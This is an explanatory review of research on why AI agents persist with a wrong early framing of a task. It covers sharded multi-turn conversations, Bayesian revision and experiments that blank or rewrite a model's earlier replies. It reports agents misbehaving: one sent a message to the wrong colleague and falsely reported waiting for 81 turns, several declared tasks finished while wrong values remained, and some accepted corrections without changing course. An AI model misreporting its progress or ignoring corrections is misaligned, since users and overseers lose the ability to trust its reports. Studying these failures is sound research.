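# Getting AI agents to revisit a wrong early framing of their task

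## What a wrong early framing is and why it might last

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses one action after another to carry out a task. Before it can start, the agent has to interpret the request, and its interpretation can be wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the ways agents fail, gives an example from robotics. An agent is told to put a block in the mismatching bowl, meaning a bowl of a different colour. It assumes the more familiar task, in which the colours match, and puts a red block in a red bowl.

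The agent's task framing was wrong, though the arm and grip worked. A task framing is the agent's working interpretation of what somebody has asked it to achieve and what would count as success. Other robots in the same catalogue have the right goal but go wrong in reaching it, which makes their errors slips. One keeps dropping its block because the gripper fails at random, and another starts stacking before it has cleared the space underneath. The difference matters for recovery because an agent can see that a dropped block doesn't match its aim. When it has put a red block in a red bowl, it finds no mismatch to correct, because the job is done by its own measure.

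An agent can fail a long task through small mistakes even when it has framed the task correctly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that required no interpretation. The models received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, were told which word to look up at each turn, and had to keep a running total. Even the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. So a long run that ends badly is not, on its own, evidence that the agent misunderstood its task.

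### What the model reads

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. It draws a token from its prediction, appends that token to its input and repeats (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*). This input, called the context, is all the text the model reads before producing its next output, including its own earlier messages. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the context. The numbers the model learned in training do not change during use, so it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

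Even within a conversation, a model has no memory in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless: by default, the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. The guide adds that developers can write earlier turns themselves and mark them as Claude's. A model that keeps its first interpretation of a task has therefore just reread that interpretation, labeled as its own. Researchers use this setup to plant an early message and observe what follows.

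An AI agent is a model running inside a harness, the software that lets it act and supplies its tools, memory and context. The model writes a command in a fixed format, the harness runs the command and appends the result to the context, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next command. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. Either one can make a wrong framing last. For example, a harness that condenses old messages into a summary may record a guess as a fact. Most of the summaries that Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined in *Clarification Is Not Correction* made an unresolved ambiguity look settled.

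An agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and observations in one run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trajectory with 201 logged events. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake. This agent had a false belief about a message rather than a wrong goal, but the example shows that an early error can last for many turns even when the agent's observations contain evidence of it.

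### Noticing, abandoning, rebuilding

Revision here means noticing that a framing is wrong, abandoning it, and rebuilding the work that rested on it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant takes the review to be a board meeting, but the user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, an inquiry into why a software rollout failed. To revise fully, the assistant would have to notice that this conflicts with its board framing, stop treating the board as the audience, and rewrite whatever made sense only for a board, such as the upbeat tone that turns the failure into a learning moment. It accepts the correction and adds some root causes, but leaves the tone alone. The tone is an example of residue, which is any trace of an abandoned framing that remains in the final work.

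Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. No agent mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but no agent acted on it, so the evidence went unused in 88% of the 68. Agents responded to a suspected error in some runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

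These figures show how the steps fail but not how often, because the sample contains only failures, and an agent that caught its misreading and recovered would usually have succeeded. Most of the errors were probably not wrong framings in the narrow sense, since only 13 of the 95 entered at the stage where the system sets its goal, constraints and acceptance criteria.

An agent's comments on a correction are also a poor guide to how far the correction has changed its work. Lin and colleagues gave two Gemini 2.5 models short dialogues with an ambiguous opening and a later clarification. On coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but revised their behaviour in only 86.4%. On writing tasks, they acknowledged it in 84.0% and revised in 94.3%, so they sometimes changed the text without mentioning the correction.

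Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, argue that an agent which changes a belief may have to change the goals, plans and actions built on it, while leaving alone whatever the new evidence does not affect. Their experiment suggests that this is hard. Models first learned from examples to label even numbers "positive", then learned that multiples of four were an exception. As they learned the exception, their accuracy tended to fall on the other even numbers, whose label had not changed. The setting is very different from an agent's work, but an agent that corrects one part of its task also risks changing parts that were right.

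### How much evidence should move an agent

An agent has to infer what a request means, and Bayes' rule is the standard for how it should weigh the evidence. An interpretation's probability after seeing some evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that evidence if the interpretation were true.

Suppose the assistant with the memo thinks there is an 80% chance the memo is for the board meeting and a 20% chance it is for the postmortem. It then finds an outage log in the user's folder. The log is 20 times more likely to be there if the memo is for the postmortem than if it is for the board meeting. Weighting each probability by this evidence gives 80 × 1 = 80 for the board meeting and 20 × 20 = 400 for the postmortem. The probability of the postmortem is now 400 out of 480, or about 83%, so the assistant should switch its best guess but not yet be certain.

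Weaker evidence may not justify switching. A clue only three times as likely under the postmortem reading as under the board reading raises the postmortem's probability to 43%, so the assistant is right to keep the board as its best guess. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 69%. An agent that compares each clue with its original 80% and discards it as too weak will never switch, however many clues arrive. A bare "are you sure?" from a user who asks that about everything is equally likely under both readings, so it shouldn't change the probabilities. Dropping the board reading because of it would be over-revision, which means abandoning a framing or answer that was right, for instance because someone objected.

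Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the final probabilities, so an ideal reasoner would not get lost, as models do, merely because a conversation reveals the task in pieces. Lin and colleagues call this failure "early posterior collapse", meaning that the model behaves as if its first reading were certain before the evidence justifies it. If the model were literally certain, every other reading would have a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise. An agent that had truly ruled out the postmortem could not reason its way back to it.

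Even after estimating how likely its framing is to be wrong, an agent has to decide whether to start over. Effort already spent is no reason to continue, since it is gone either way, but the extra work of restarting still counts because it lies ahead. Suppose the right memo is worth 100, the wrong one is worth nothing, and the extra work of starting over rather than finishing the current draft subtracts *c*. If *p* is the probability that the current framing is wrong, and there is only one alternative, then restarting is worth 100*p* − *c* and continuing is worth 100(1 − *p*). Restarting is therefore better when *p* exceeds (100 + *c*)/200, which is 50% when *c* is 0 and 70% when *c* is 40. At the example's 83%, restarting is better unless *c* is more than about 67.

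The hours already worked affect that sum only indirectly, by leaving less work to finish the current draft and so raising *c*. An agent deep into a task may therefore be right to require stronger evidence than it would have needed at the start, and an observer cannot call it stubborn just because it carried on. The same reasoning favours early checks, since Wang, Bai and colleagues note that early planning errors become harder to undo as later steps come to depend on them. When neither framing is clearly more likely to be right, asking the user is often better than gambling on one.

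### Four explanations for persistence

Some agents keep a wrong framing for longer than this standard allows. There are at least four possible explanations, and they predict different results when a researcher changes one thing about the situation.

| Explanation | Relabel the old text as someone else's | Delete the old text but keep the work | Point out the error plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency pressure | Persistence weakens | Persistence weakens | Persistence may continue |
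| Imitation of the context | No change | Persistence disappears | Some persistence while the text remains |
| Failure to notice | No change | Helps only if the evidence then stands out | Persistence disappears |
| Entanglement | No change | Persistence continues | The agent agrees, but residue remains |

Consistency pressure is the tendency to keep a position because one has already taken it, whatever the evidence. The idea comes from human psychology. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs, or a belief and an action, conflict. They often relieve it by adjusting a belief, so someone who has defended a view in public finds new reasons to think it true. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. A manager who backed a project may keep funding it after losses that would lead a newcomer to close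 it.

Experimenters have looked for both effects in language models. If the explanation is right, a model should be less likely to give up a mistake it made itself than the same mistake made by someone else. But a model with no memory can recognise its own work only by the label on the text or by something familiar in the writing. A message that a researcher inserts under the model's name may therefore count as its own, even though the model didn't write it.

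Imitation can preserve an error without any motive, because models learn in training to continue text the way it usually continues, and a page full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running totals by replacing the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models also showed the effect, but the "thinking" models of 2025, which reason at length before they answer, did not. The result fits imitation well but doesn't exclude consistency pressure, because the invented answers appeared in the model's own turns. Addition errors may also behave differently from a misread task.

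Evidence counts against the crudest version of imitation, in which a model repeats whatever value it can see. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents just after they had entered a wrong value and let another model take over. In one condition, they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value. This should have helped a model that copies, but the new model got only 44% of its next few entries right, compared with 50% when the history was left alone. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value did help, raising the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. The note and the rewritten history differ in position and apparent author as well as in truth, so these results don't rule out subtler kinds of imitation.

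The simplest explanation is that agents fail to notice the contrary evidence, which is plausible given the 41 runs in which no agent mentioned it. An agent may read the evidence without recognizing that it conflicts with the framing. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe agents that commit to an assumption early and then treat later output as confirming it, when that output should have prompted a check. But failure to notice doesn't seem to explain every case. A plain correction should fix it, yet in many of the dialogues that Lin and colleagues studied, residue remained even though the correction was short, recent and explicit.

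The remaining possible explanation is entanglement, in which the early assumption has spread into work already built. A wrong guess about a memo's audience may affect a few sentences, but a wrong guess about a program's inputs shapes its data formats, interfaces and order of operations. Lin and colleagues scored residue at 0.256 in coding tasks, 0.141 in planning and 0.125 in writing, which is the order we would expect if entanglement were the cause. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the coding tasks may have been harder (models succeeded at 24% of them, against 69% of the writing tasks) and one of the two models tested also served as the judge. Lin and colleagues also do not rule out that the models give too much weight to recent text or follow instructions unreliably.

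With agents, the entangled work can be outside the context, in a file or a database. Pakhomov and colleagues froze agents as they wrote to a database, then varied whether the history reported that the write had succeeded and whether the database really contained the change. A report of success cut the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was there. Cleaning up the history without correcting the database therefore hides the agent's only clue to the error. This mismatch also arises without researchers creating it. In the unedited runs that supplied the study's wrong entries, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and 393 of those still held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed.

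## Conversations that reveal the task piece by piece

People often leave something out when they ask a chatbot for help, then add it in a later message. By then the model has usually replied, and its reply may rest on a guess about the missing part. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that models can do from a complete instruction, gave the instruction in pieces, and measured how much worse the models did. Several later studies reuse their design, and the paper won a best-paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page.

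### How the test works

One of the instructions is a school arithmetic problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt each hour, which leaves a net gain of 12, so the answer is five hours.

Laban and colleagues split a word problem about making snowballs into five pieces, which they call shards. The first shard asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the fight. The others add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model given every shard except the one about melting can already calculate an answer of three hours. When it is given that last shard, it has to recognize that three hours is wrong, discard it and recalculate.

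Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best at each turn, and rewords it lightly. If the assistant asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can answer right away. The assistant isn't told that the instruction will arrive in pieces. It may reply with a question, a discussion or a full answer. The software checks each full answer, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out.

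Each model also receives every task in two single-message forms. The "full" form is the original instruction, and the "concat" form is a bulleted list of all the shards. The list is a check on the rewording, because if splitting the snowball problem had lost information, models would fail on the list too. If they solve the problem from the list but fail in the conversation, the conversation must be the cause.

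Laban and colleagues prepared about 100 instructions for each of six tasks. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each form, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. These are the scores, out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A function in Python | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
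| Database | A query in the database language SQL | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Actions | Commands that operate other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Math | The answer to a school word problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, with scores falling by an average of 39% relative to the full instruction. When models got the same pieces all at once as a list, they kept 95% of their full-instruction score. That figure is high partly by design, because Laban and colleagues had discarded instructions on which models did much worse with the list in trial runs. Still, it means that information lost in splitting the instructions can't explain a 39% drop.

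The choice of baseline can hide the effect. *SCB* (2026), which adapts the test to models that converse in speech, found that GPT-4o Realtime solved 81.6% of the tasks from the list and 76.6% in sharded conversations. It solved 70.0% from full instructions, so using that baseline makes sharding look like an improvement.

Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its full score, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, with OpenAI's o3 keeping 64.1% and DeepSeek-R1 60.8%.

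These losses are more striking because the scoring gives sharded conversations an advantage. As Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper, a sharded conversation earns the score of its best answer at any turn, whereas a model given the full instruction gets only one attempt. If a model gave the right answer by luck before it had all the facts, the conversation would still count as a success.

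Splitting a task across turns does no harm when the model can handle each piece separately. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence German documents about as well when the sentences arrived two at a time as when they arrived together. A new sentence doesn't change the earlier translation, but learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer. The trouble therefore seems to come from having to rework an answer rather than from the conversation's length.

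Splitting an instruction into only two pieces can lower a model's score. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's score in its worst runs fell from 81 to 38 when the instruction came in two pieces instead of one. These instructions were more complex than most, as Laban and colleagues point out, so the drop may be smaller for a simpler request.

### Less able or less reliable

A model's average score can fall because it can no longer do some tasks at all, or because it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, which let them distinguish the two. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score, roughly what it achieves in its best runs. Its unreliability is the difference between that score and its 10th-percentile score, roughly what it achieves in its worst runs.

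The paper illustrates this with an imaginary model and ten instructions. When the instructions are given in full, the model always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so it averages 90%. In sharded conversations it averages 60%. If it always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude has dropped from 90 to 60 and its unreliability is still zero. But if it solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90 and its unreliability has risen from 0 to 90.

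The real models were closer to the case with mixed runs. Aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%, and the typical gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction was about 50 points. We would expect this if an early guess decides the outcome, because the same model would do well after a lucky guess and badly after an unlucky one.

The measure exaggerates the contrast, though. In four of the six tasks, answers are either right or wrong. If a model solves such a task in eight runs out of ten rather than all ten, it counts as having no loss of aptitude and the largest possible loss of reliability. Almost any moderate decline will therefore show up as unreliability. It is safer to conclude that receiving the task in pieces rarely makes it impossible, since the same model often succeeds with the same information.

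Some of the variation comes from chance in how models generate text, which developers can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points on full instructions, but it stayed around 30 in sharded conversations, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Laban and colleagues think tiny differences in an early turn grow as the conversation goes on. At ordinary settings, the simulated user's wording varies too. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which repeats the test with document search, lists five wordings of a single clue from 15 conversations.

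### What the models do wrong

Laban and colleagues suggest that the model answers before it knows enough, invents the missing details, and then builds on that answer when it should start over. Their evidence is stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

On four of the six tasks, models usually tried to give a full answer at the first turn. On the other two, code and math, the timing varied enough to compare early attempts with late ones. Conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth.

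That difference doesn't prove that waiting helps. The models chose when to answer, and they may have waited on problems that were easier for other reasons. The grouping may also account for some of the difference. A conversation stops as soon as an answer is right, so a successful first attempt always falls on the last turn. If the groups are based on the number of turns that took place, every such success is counted as late, however early it came.

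The evidence that models invent details is indirect. On five of the six tasks, models scored 10 to 50% higher in conversations where their replies were shortest than in those where they were longest. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for. This is plausible, but they didn't count the assumptions, and on the Actions task models scored lowest when their replies were shortest.

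The evidence that models relied on their earlier answers is clearer. In four tasks where the researchers measured length, the last answers in sharded conversations tended to be 20 to 300% longer than answers to a complete instruction. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 when the instruction was complete. The extra code may be left over from earlier guesses and happen not to break the program. Length alone can't confirm this, because a program can also grow when a model adds code for each new requirement separately instead of finding a compact solution.

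Models can also neglect the middle of a conversation, which has little to do with commitment. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at each turn and the model updates its summary. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third. A model that neglects these middle turns can miss a requirement in them without ever having held a wrong view of the task.

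The sharded design is also an imperfect test of whether models revise a wrong framing. The opening shard always states the main goal correctly, so the model usually has to guess only a detail. The simulated user seldom tells the model it has made a mistake. In the snowball conversation, the user mentions the melting without saying that three hours was wrong. A model that sticks to three hours may have failed to notice the conflict, rather than noticed it and been unable to change its answer.

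### Newer models and real users

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, still measured drops of about 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5. The effect has therefore lasted through more than one generation of models, but training can remove much of it. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in sharded conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%.

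How often this happens to real users is harder to say. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and don't claim that it measures natural conversation. They expect real losses to be larger, because their simulated user always supplies everything the model needs eventually and never gives up or changes its mind. They also cite an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey a full instruction through a chat and did so completely only 34% of the time.

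Direct comparisons between simulated and real users give some support to this expectation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the user in a set of customer-service tasks for agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and made agents look more successful than they were with people. But in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately hard tasks and worse on the hardest. Neither study used sharded instructions. A real person might also object to the three-hour answer, which would give the model a signal that Laban's simulated user rarely gives.

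### When the user says what was meant

Lin and colleagues study conversations in which that signal does arrive, as when the user explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem.

Their ideal assistant follows Bayes' rule. If *D* is the dialogue so far, *z* one possible reading of the request and *c* the clarification, it updates each reading like this:

*p*(*z* | *D*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *z*, *D*) × *p*(*z* | *D*)

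The board-meeting reading is *z*⁻ and the postmortem reading is *z*⁺. A user who wanted a memo for the board would be very unlikely to say it was for a postmortem, so once the user says this, *p*(*z*⁻ | *D*, *c*) should fall almost to zero. After an early posterior collapse, it doesn't fall that far, and *z*⁻ still influences the assistant's output.

Lin and colleagues don't observe these probabilities inside the model. They infer the lingering influence of *z*⁻ from residue in the final output *y*. If φ(*y*, *z*) is how strongly the output supports a reading, one version of their residue score is

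max(0, φ(*y*, *z*⁻) − φ(*y*, *z*⁺)).

This version is too lenient. A memo that mostly suits engineers but keeps some boardroom polish supports *z*⁺ more than *z*⁻, so it scores zero, even though that polish is what the paper means by residue. The paper also allows any evaluator that detects traces of the old reading, and its experiments use a model as the judge. A deeper problem is that residue is the main evidence for the lingering influence, so the account, though it describes the failure precisely, needs independent support before it can explain why residue occurs.

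A small side experiment on what models do before any clarification offers some support. Given ambiguous requests, the models asked a clarifying question in only 15% of cases and committed to a wrong reading in 42.5%. Premature commitment is therefore common, at least on these tasks, but these rates don't establish whether it causes the later failures.

The main test of that is to change the order of the information. Lin and colleagues generated 290 writing, planning and coding tasks and added 50 handwritten ones for pilot and harder tests. They compared three versions of the same task. One states the task in full, one puts the clarification before the ambiguous request, and one puts the ambiguous request first. These are the shares of tasks each model completed successfully.

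| Model | Full | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous request came first, as the theory predicts. But when the clarification came first, leaving no wrong reading to abandon, Pro's score still fell by 4.2 points and Flash's by 6.9. That is roughly 40% of what each model lost when the ambiguous request came first. Premature commitment could explain at most the remaining 7.2 points for Pro and 9.7 for Flash. Those differences are much smaller than the losses in the sharded test, and Lin and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

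### Other explanations for the order effect

Lin and colleagues don't rule out a simple bias towards recent text, but that bias predicts the opposite result. When the ambiguous request comes first, the clarification is the more recent message, so a model that favours recent text should do best in that order. The results fit better with a model that gives extra weight to the opening message. The ambiguous request would then dominate because of its position, whether or not the model had committed to a reading.

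Brittle instruction-following could also explain the failures, since a model might treat the clarification as a small request of its own and lose track of the original requirements. This doesn't look like the main problem for Pro, which met 74% of the explicit constraints in all three orders while its success rate fell. Pro must have gotten something less explicit wrong, such as the intended audience. Flash met 77.9% of the constraints in the full version and 71.8% when the ambiguous request came first, so part of its decline may be ordinary forgetting or carelessness.

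Residue from old readings may account for only a minority of the coding failures. The residue scores, such as 0.256 for coding, are averages on a graded scale that can exceed 1, so they aren't the percentage of outputs with residue. If the judge gives only whole-number scores, at most about a quarter of the coding outputs contained any. Models failed about three-quarters of the coding tasks, so at least about half of all coding outputs would have failed without any residue that the judge could detect. Many of the tasks were simply hard, since models failed about 40% of them even in their full versions.

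The gap between acknowledging a correction and acting on it is also modest, at 7.1 points in coding and 3.1 in planning. Across all tasks, Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it revised, and Flash did the reverse. Because these are overall rates, the share of coding dialogues in which a model accepted the correction without changing course could be anywhere from 7.1% to 13.6%, the share in which it didn't revise at all. So models changed course in most coding dialogues, and most of the coding failures probably came from incomplete rebuilding or the difficulty of the task.

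Another result does not fit the theory well. When Lin and colleagues had the models reason step by step, the models committed to a wrong interpretation in their written reasoning in only 7.5% of cases. Yet in their comparison of methods, step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate only from 43.2% to 44.3%. If premature commitment caused most of the failures, we would expect a larger gain. They reply that a model can commit without saying so, through the structure of its code or its choice of examples. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test by reading what models write.

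The judge also adds uncertainty, because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both Flash and itself. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), another test with simulated users, calls this self-evaluation. Pro showed no obvious favouritism, since it gave itself lower success rates than it gave Flash. But a model that doesn't notice boardroom polish while writing may also miss it while judging, in which case the true amount of residue is higher than measured. Laban and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they could run the code and check the sums, and only their summary task relied on a model to judge quality. They also tested 15 models from eight families, whereas Lin and colleagues tested two from one family.

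Both studies leave the model's earlier replies in the conversation. A model that answered three hours and never changed its answer to five may have been defending the first answer, copying it, or overlooking the melting. To find out which, researchers have to keep the user's messages the same and change what the model appears to have said.

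## Experiments that edit the model's own earlier messages

A model that gives a wrong answer early in a conversation often gives a wrong answer at the end too. The early answer may have contributed to the later error, or the task may have been hard enough to cause both. To test whether the earlier replies made the last one worse, researchers take a finished conversation, keep every user message, replace the model's earlier replies with neutral text, and have the model write its last reply again. If the new reply is better than one written with the original history, something in the earlier replies was making the last reply worse.

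### Blanking every reply

Li and colleagues applied this method to sharded conversations. They gave five models the 627 instructions from Laban's test and scored the last reply on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the task in pieces lowered the score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

They then replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last one again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. The five losses average 0.186, so replacing the replies recovered only about 15% of what the models had lost.

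Even that small gain could have come from shortening the model's input. To check, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each blanked reply had as many words as the original. The gain in this sample was 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the single word, so the replies' content mattered more than their length.

Results also varied widely around the average, both by task and by model. On tasks that required function calls (commands to other software), blanking raised scores by 0.223, and all five models gained. On code it lowered scores by 0.133, and four of the five models lost, possibly because a function call is short enough to write afresh from the user's messages, whereas a half-finished program contains work the model would have to redo. Across all tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 on average, while the other four models gained.

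### Why blanket deletion is a poor cure

On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, we can count how many conversations blanking rescued and how many it spoiled.

| Original result | Right after blanking | Wrong after blanking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,134 | 195 | 1,329 |
| Wrong | 303 | 292 | 595 |
| Total | 1,437 | 487 | 1,924 |

Blanking turned 303 of the 595 failures (51%) into successes, but it also turned 195 of the 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. The net gain of 108 conversations out of 1,924 raised the success rate from 69% to 75%.

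Blanking is worthwhile only if the model fails often enough. Suppose it still fixes 51% of failing conversations and breaks 15% of successful ones. If *f* is the share of conversations that fail, blanking helps only when 0.51*f* is greater than 0.15(1 − *f*), or *f* is above about 22%. A model that already succeeds in 85% of its conversations would do worse. Blanking only the conversations that were going to fail would have raised the success rate to 85%, but whoever runs the harness doesn't know in advance which those are.

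The remaining 292 failures occurred even though the models could not see any of their earlier answers, so copying or defending those answers cannot be the whole explanation. The task may have been too hard, or the model may have struggled to combine requirements spread over several messages.

Some of the 303 rescues must also be luck, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. Li and colleagues checked for this on 40 Qwen3-14B conversations that had gone badly, by having the model rewrite its last reply with the history unchanged. Blanking beat this unedited replay by 0.358. The gap is large partly because these conversations had little room to get worse. It confirms that the earlier replies caused some of the failures, but we can't use it to work out how many of the 303 rescues were luck.

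### Blanking one reply at a time

In a procedure they call Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues blanked one of the model's replies, kept everything before it unchanged, and had the model rewrite its later replies to the user's original messages. They did this for each earlier reply in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than it did with the full instruction.

Of the 237 conversations, 151 (63.7%) had at least one reply whose removal improved the final score, and 100 of those had more than one. Averaged over conversations, blanking a reply helped 31.5% of the time, made no difference 57.6% of the time and did harm 10.8% of the time.

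The 63.7% figure probably overstates how many conversations contained a harmful reply, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If rewriting the later replies turned a failure into a success one time in ten by luck alone, six independent attempts would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. Luck did play some part, because when Li and colleagues ran 60 of the most influential edits three times each, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time, even at temperature zero.

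The effect of blanking a reply can be estimated more fairly by comparing it with an unedited replay, in which the later replies are rewritten but nothing is blanked. On the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, blanking a reply scored 0.085 higher on average than the unedited replay. The gain over the original scores in all 237 conversations was 0.148, but that figure includes luck.

Removing early replies helped slightly more than removing later ones, but the correlation between a reply's position and the effect of removing it was only −0.139. The correlation would probably be stronger if an early misreading were the main problem. Because it is so weak, a rule such as "discard the first reply" would not reliably find the harmful replies.

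Li and colleagues also searched Qwen3-14B's internal activity for a sign of harm. Edits that helped tended to change the model's later internal states slightly more than edits that made no difference, but they found no single signature that held across tasks. The amount of attention a reply received, meaning its weight in computing the next token, didn't distinguish influential replies from the rest. Shifts in attention after an edit distinguished them only in function-call tasks, and the spread of the change through later turns did so only in code.

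### Invented details in real conversations

Real users change the subject and ask unrelated questions, unlike the simulated user in a sharded conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 350 conversations between people and chatbots. Four models answered the later messages with and without the earlier replies, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Removing the replies lowered quality modestly in the main test, but replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text.

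One reason is that 36.4% of the later messages were self-contained requests. Others make no sense without the history. For example, a user who had asked for references wrote "The second one is not working", which a model can't act on unless it can see the earlier list.

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors and habits that spread from earlier replies into later ones. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for it in 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote for 150 of the conversations. Haiku flagged 14.3% of the replies, and 39.3% of the conversations contained at least one flagged reply. The most common kind was a reply that kept to the content or task structure of an earlier one despite a new instruction. This kind is the closest match to a persistent wrong framing, and it had 39 cases, or about 5% of replies.

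In one of the coding conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote code that used Vico, a library for drawing charts on Android, and invented the import paths. The user said the code was wrong and supplied a correct example. GPT-5.2 agreed and changed the function names to match the example, but kept its invented paths. When Huang and colleagues removed its earlier replies, it produced the right paths. The model could therefore produce the correct paths, but did not do so while its wrong ones were still in the conversation.

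Another case comes from a sharded arithmetic problem. John has an 80-foot tree, can use 80% of it, cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes 5 planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. The usable 64 feet make 16 logs and 80 planks, which sell for $96. Given only the tree's height, Qwen3-4B assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It then built each later answer on the one before, reaching 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and $97.80.

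The invented diameter, which Huang and colleagues blame for the error, should have cancelled out, since a log's share of the tree's volume is the same as its share of the length. The model got the arithmetic wrong. A cylinder of that size has a volume of 43.6 cubic feet, which would have led to 16 logs and the right answer. The needless assumption added the calculation that went wrong, and the model never checked it, even when it arrived at three-tenths of a log.

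Earlier replies can also lead a model to revise too much. In a problem about tea at a party, GPT-5.2 was told that 10 quarts were left over and that four students had drunk 1.5 quarts each. It correctly answered that there had been 16 quarts, or 4 gallons, at the start. The user then added that 16 students had drunk 2 quarts each. GPT-5.2 treated this as a replacement for the first group and answered 10.5 gallons. With its earlier replies removed, it counted both groups and correctly answered 12 gallons.

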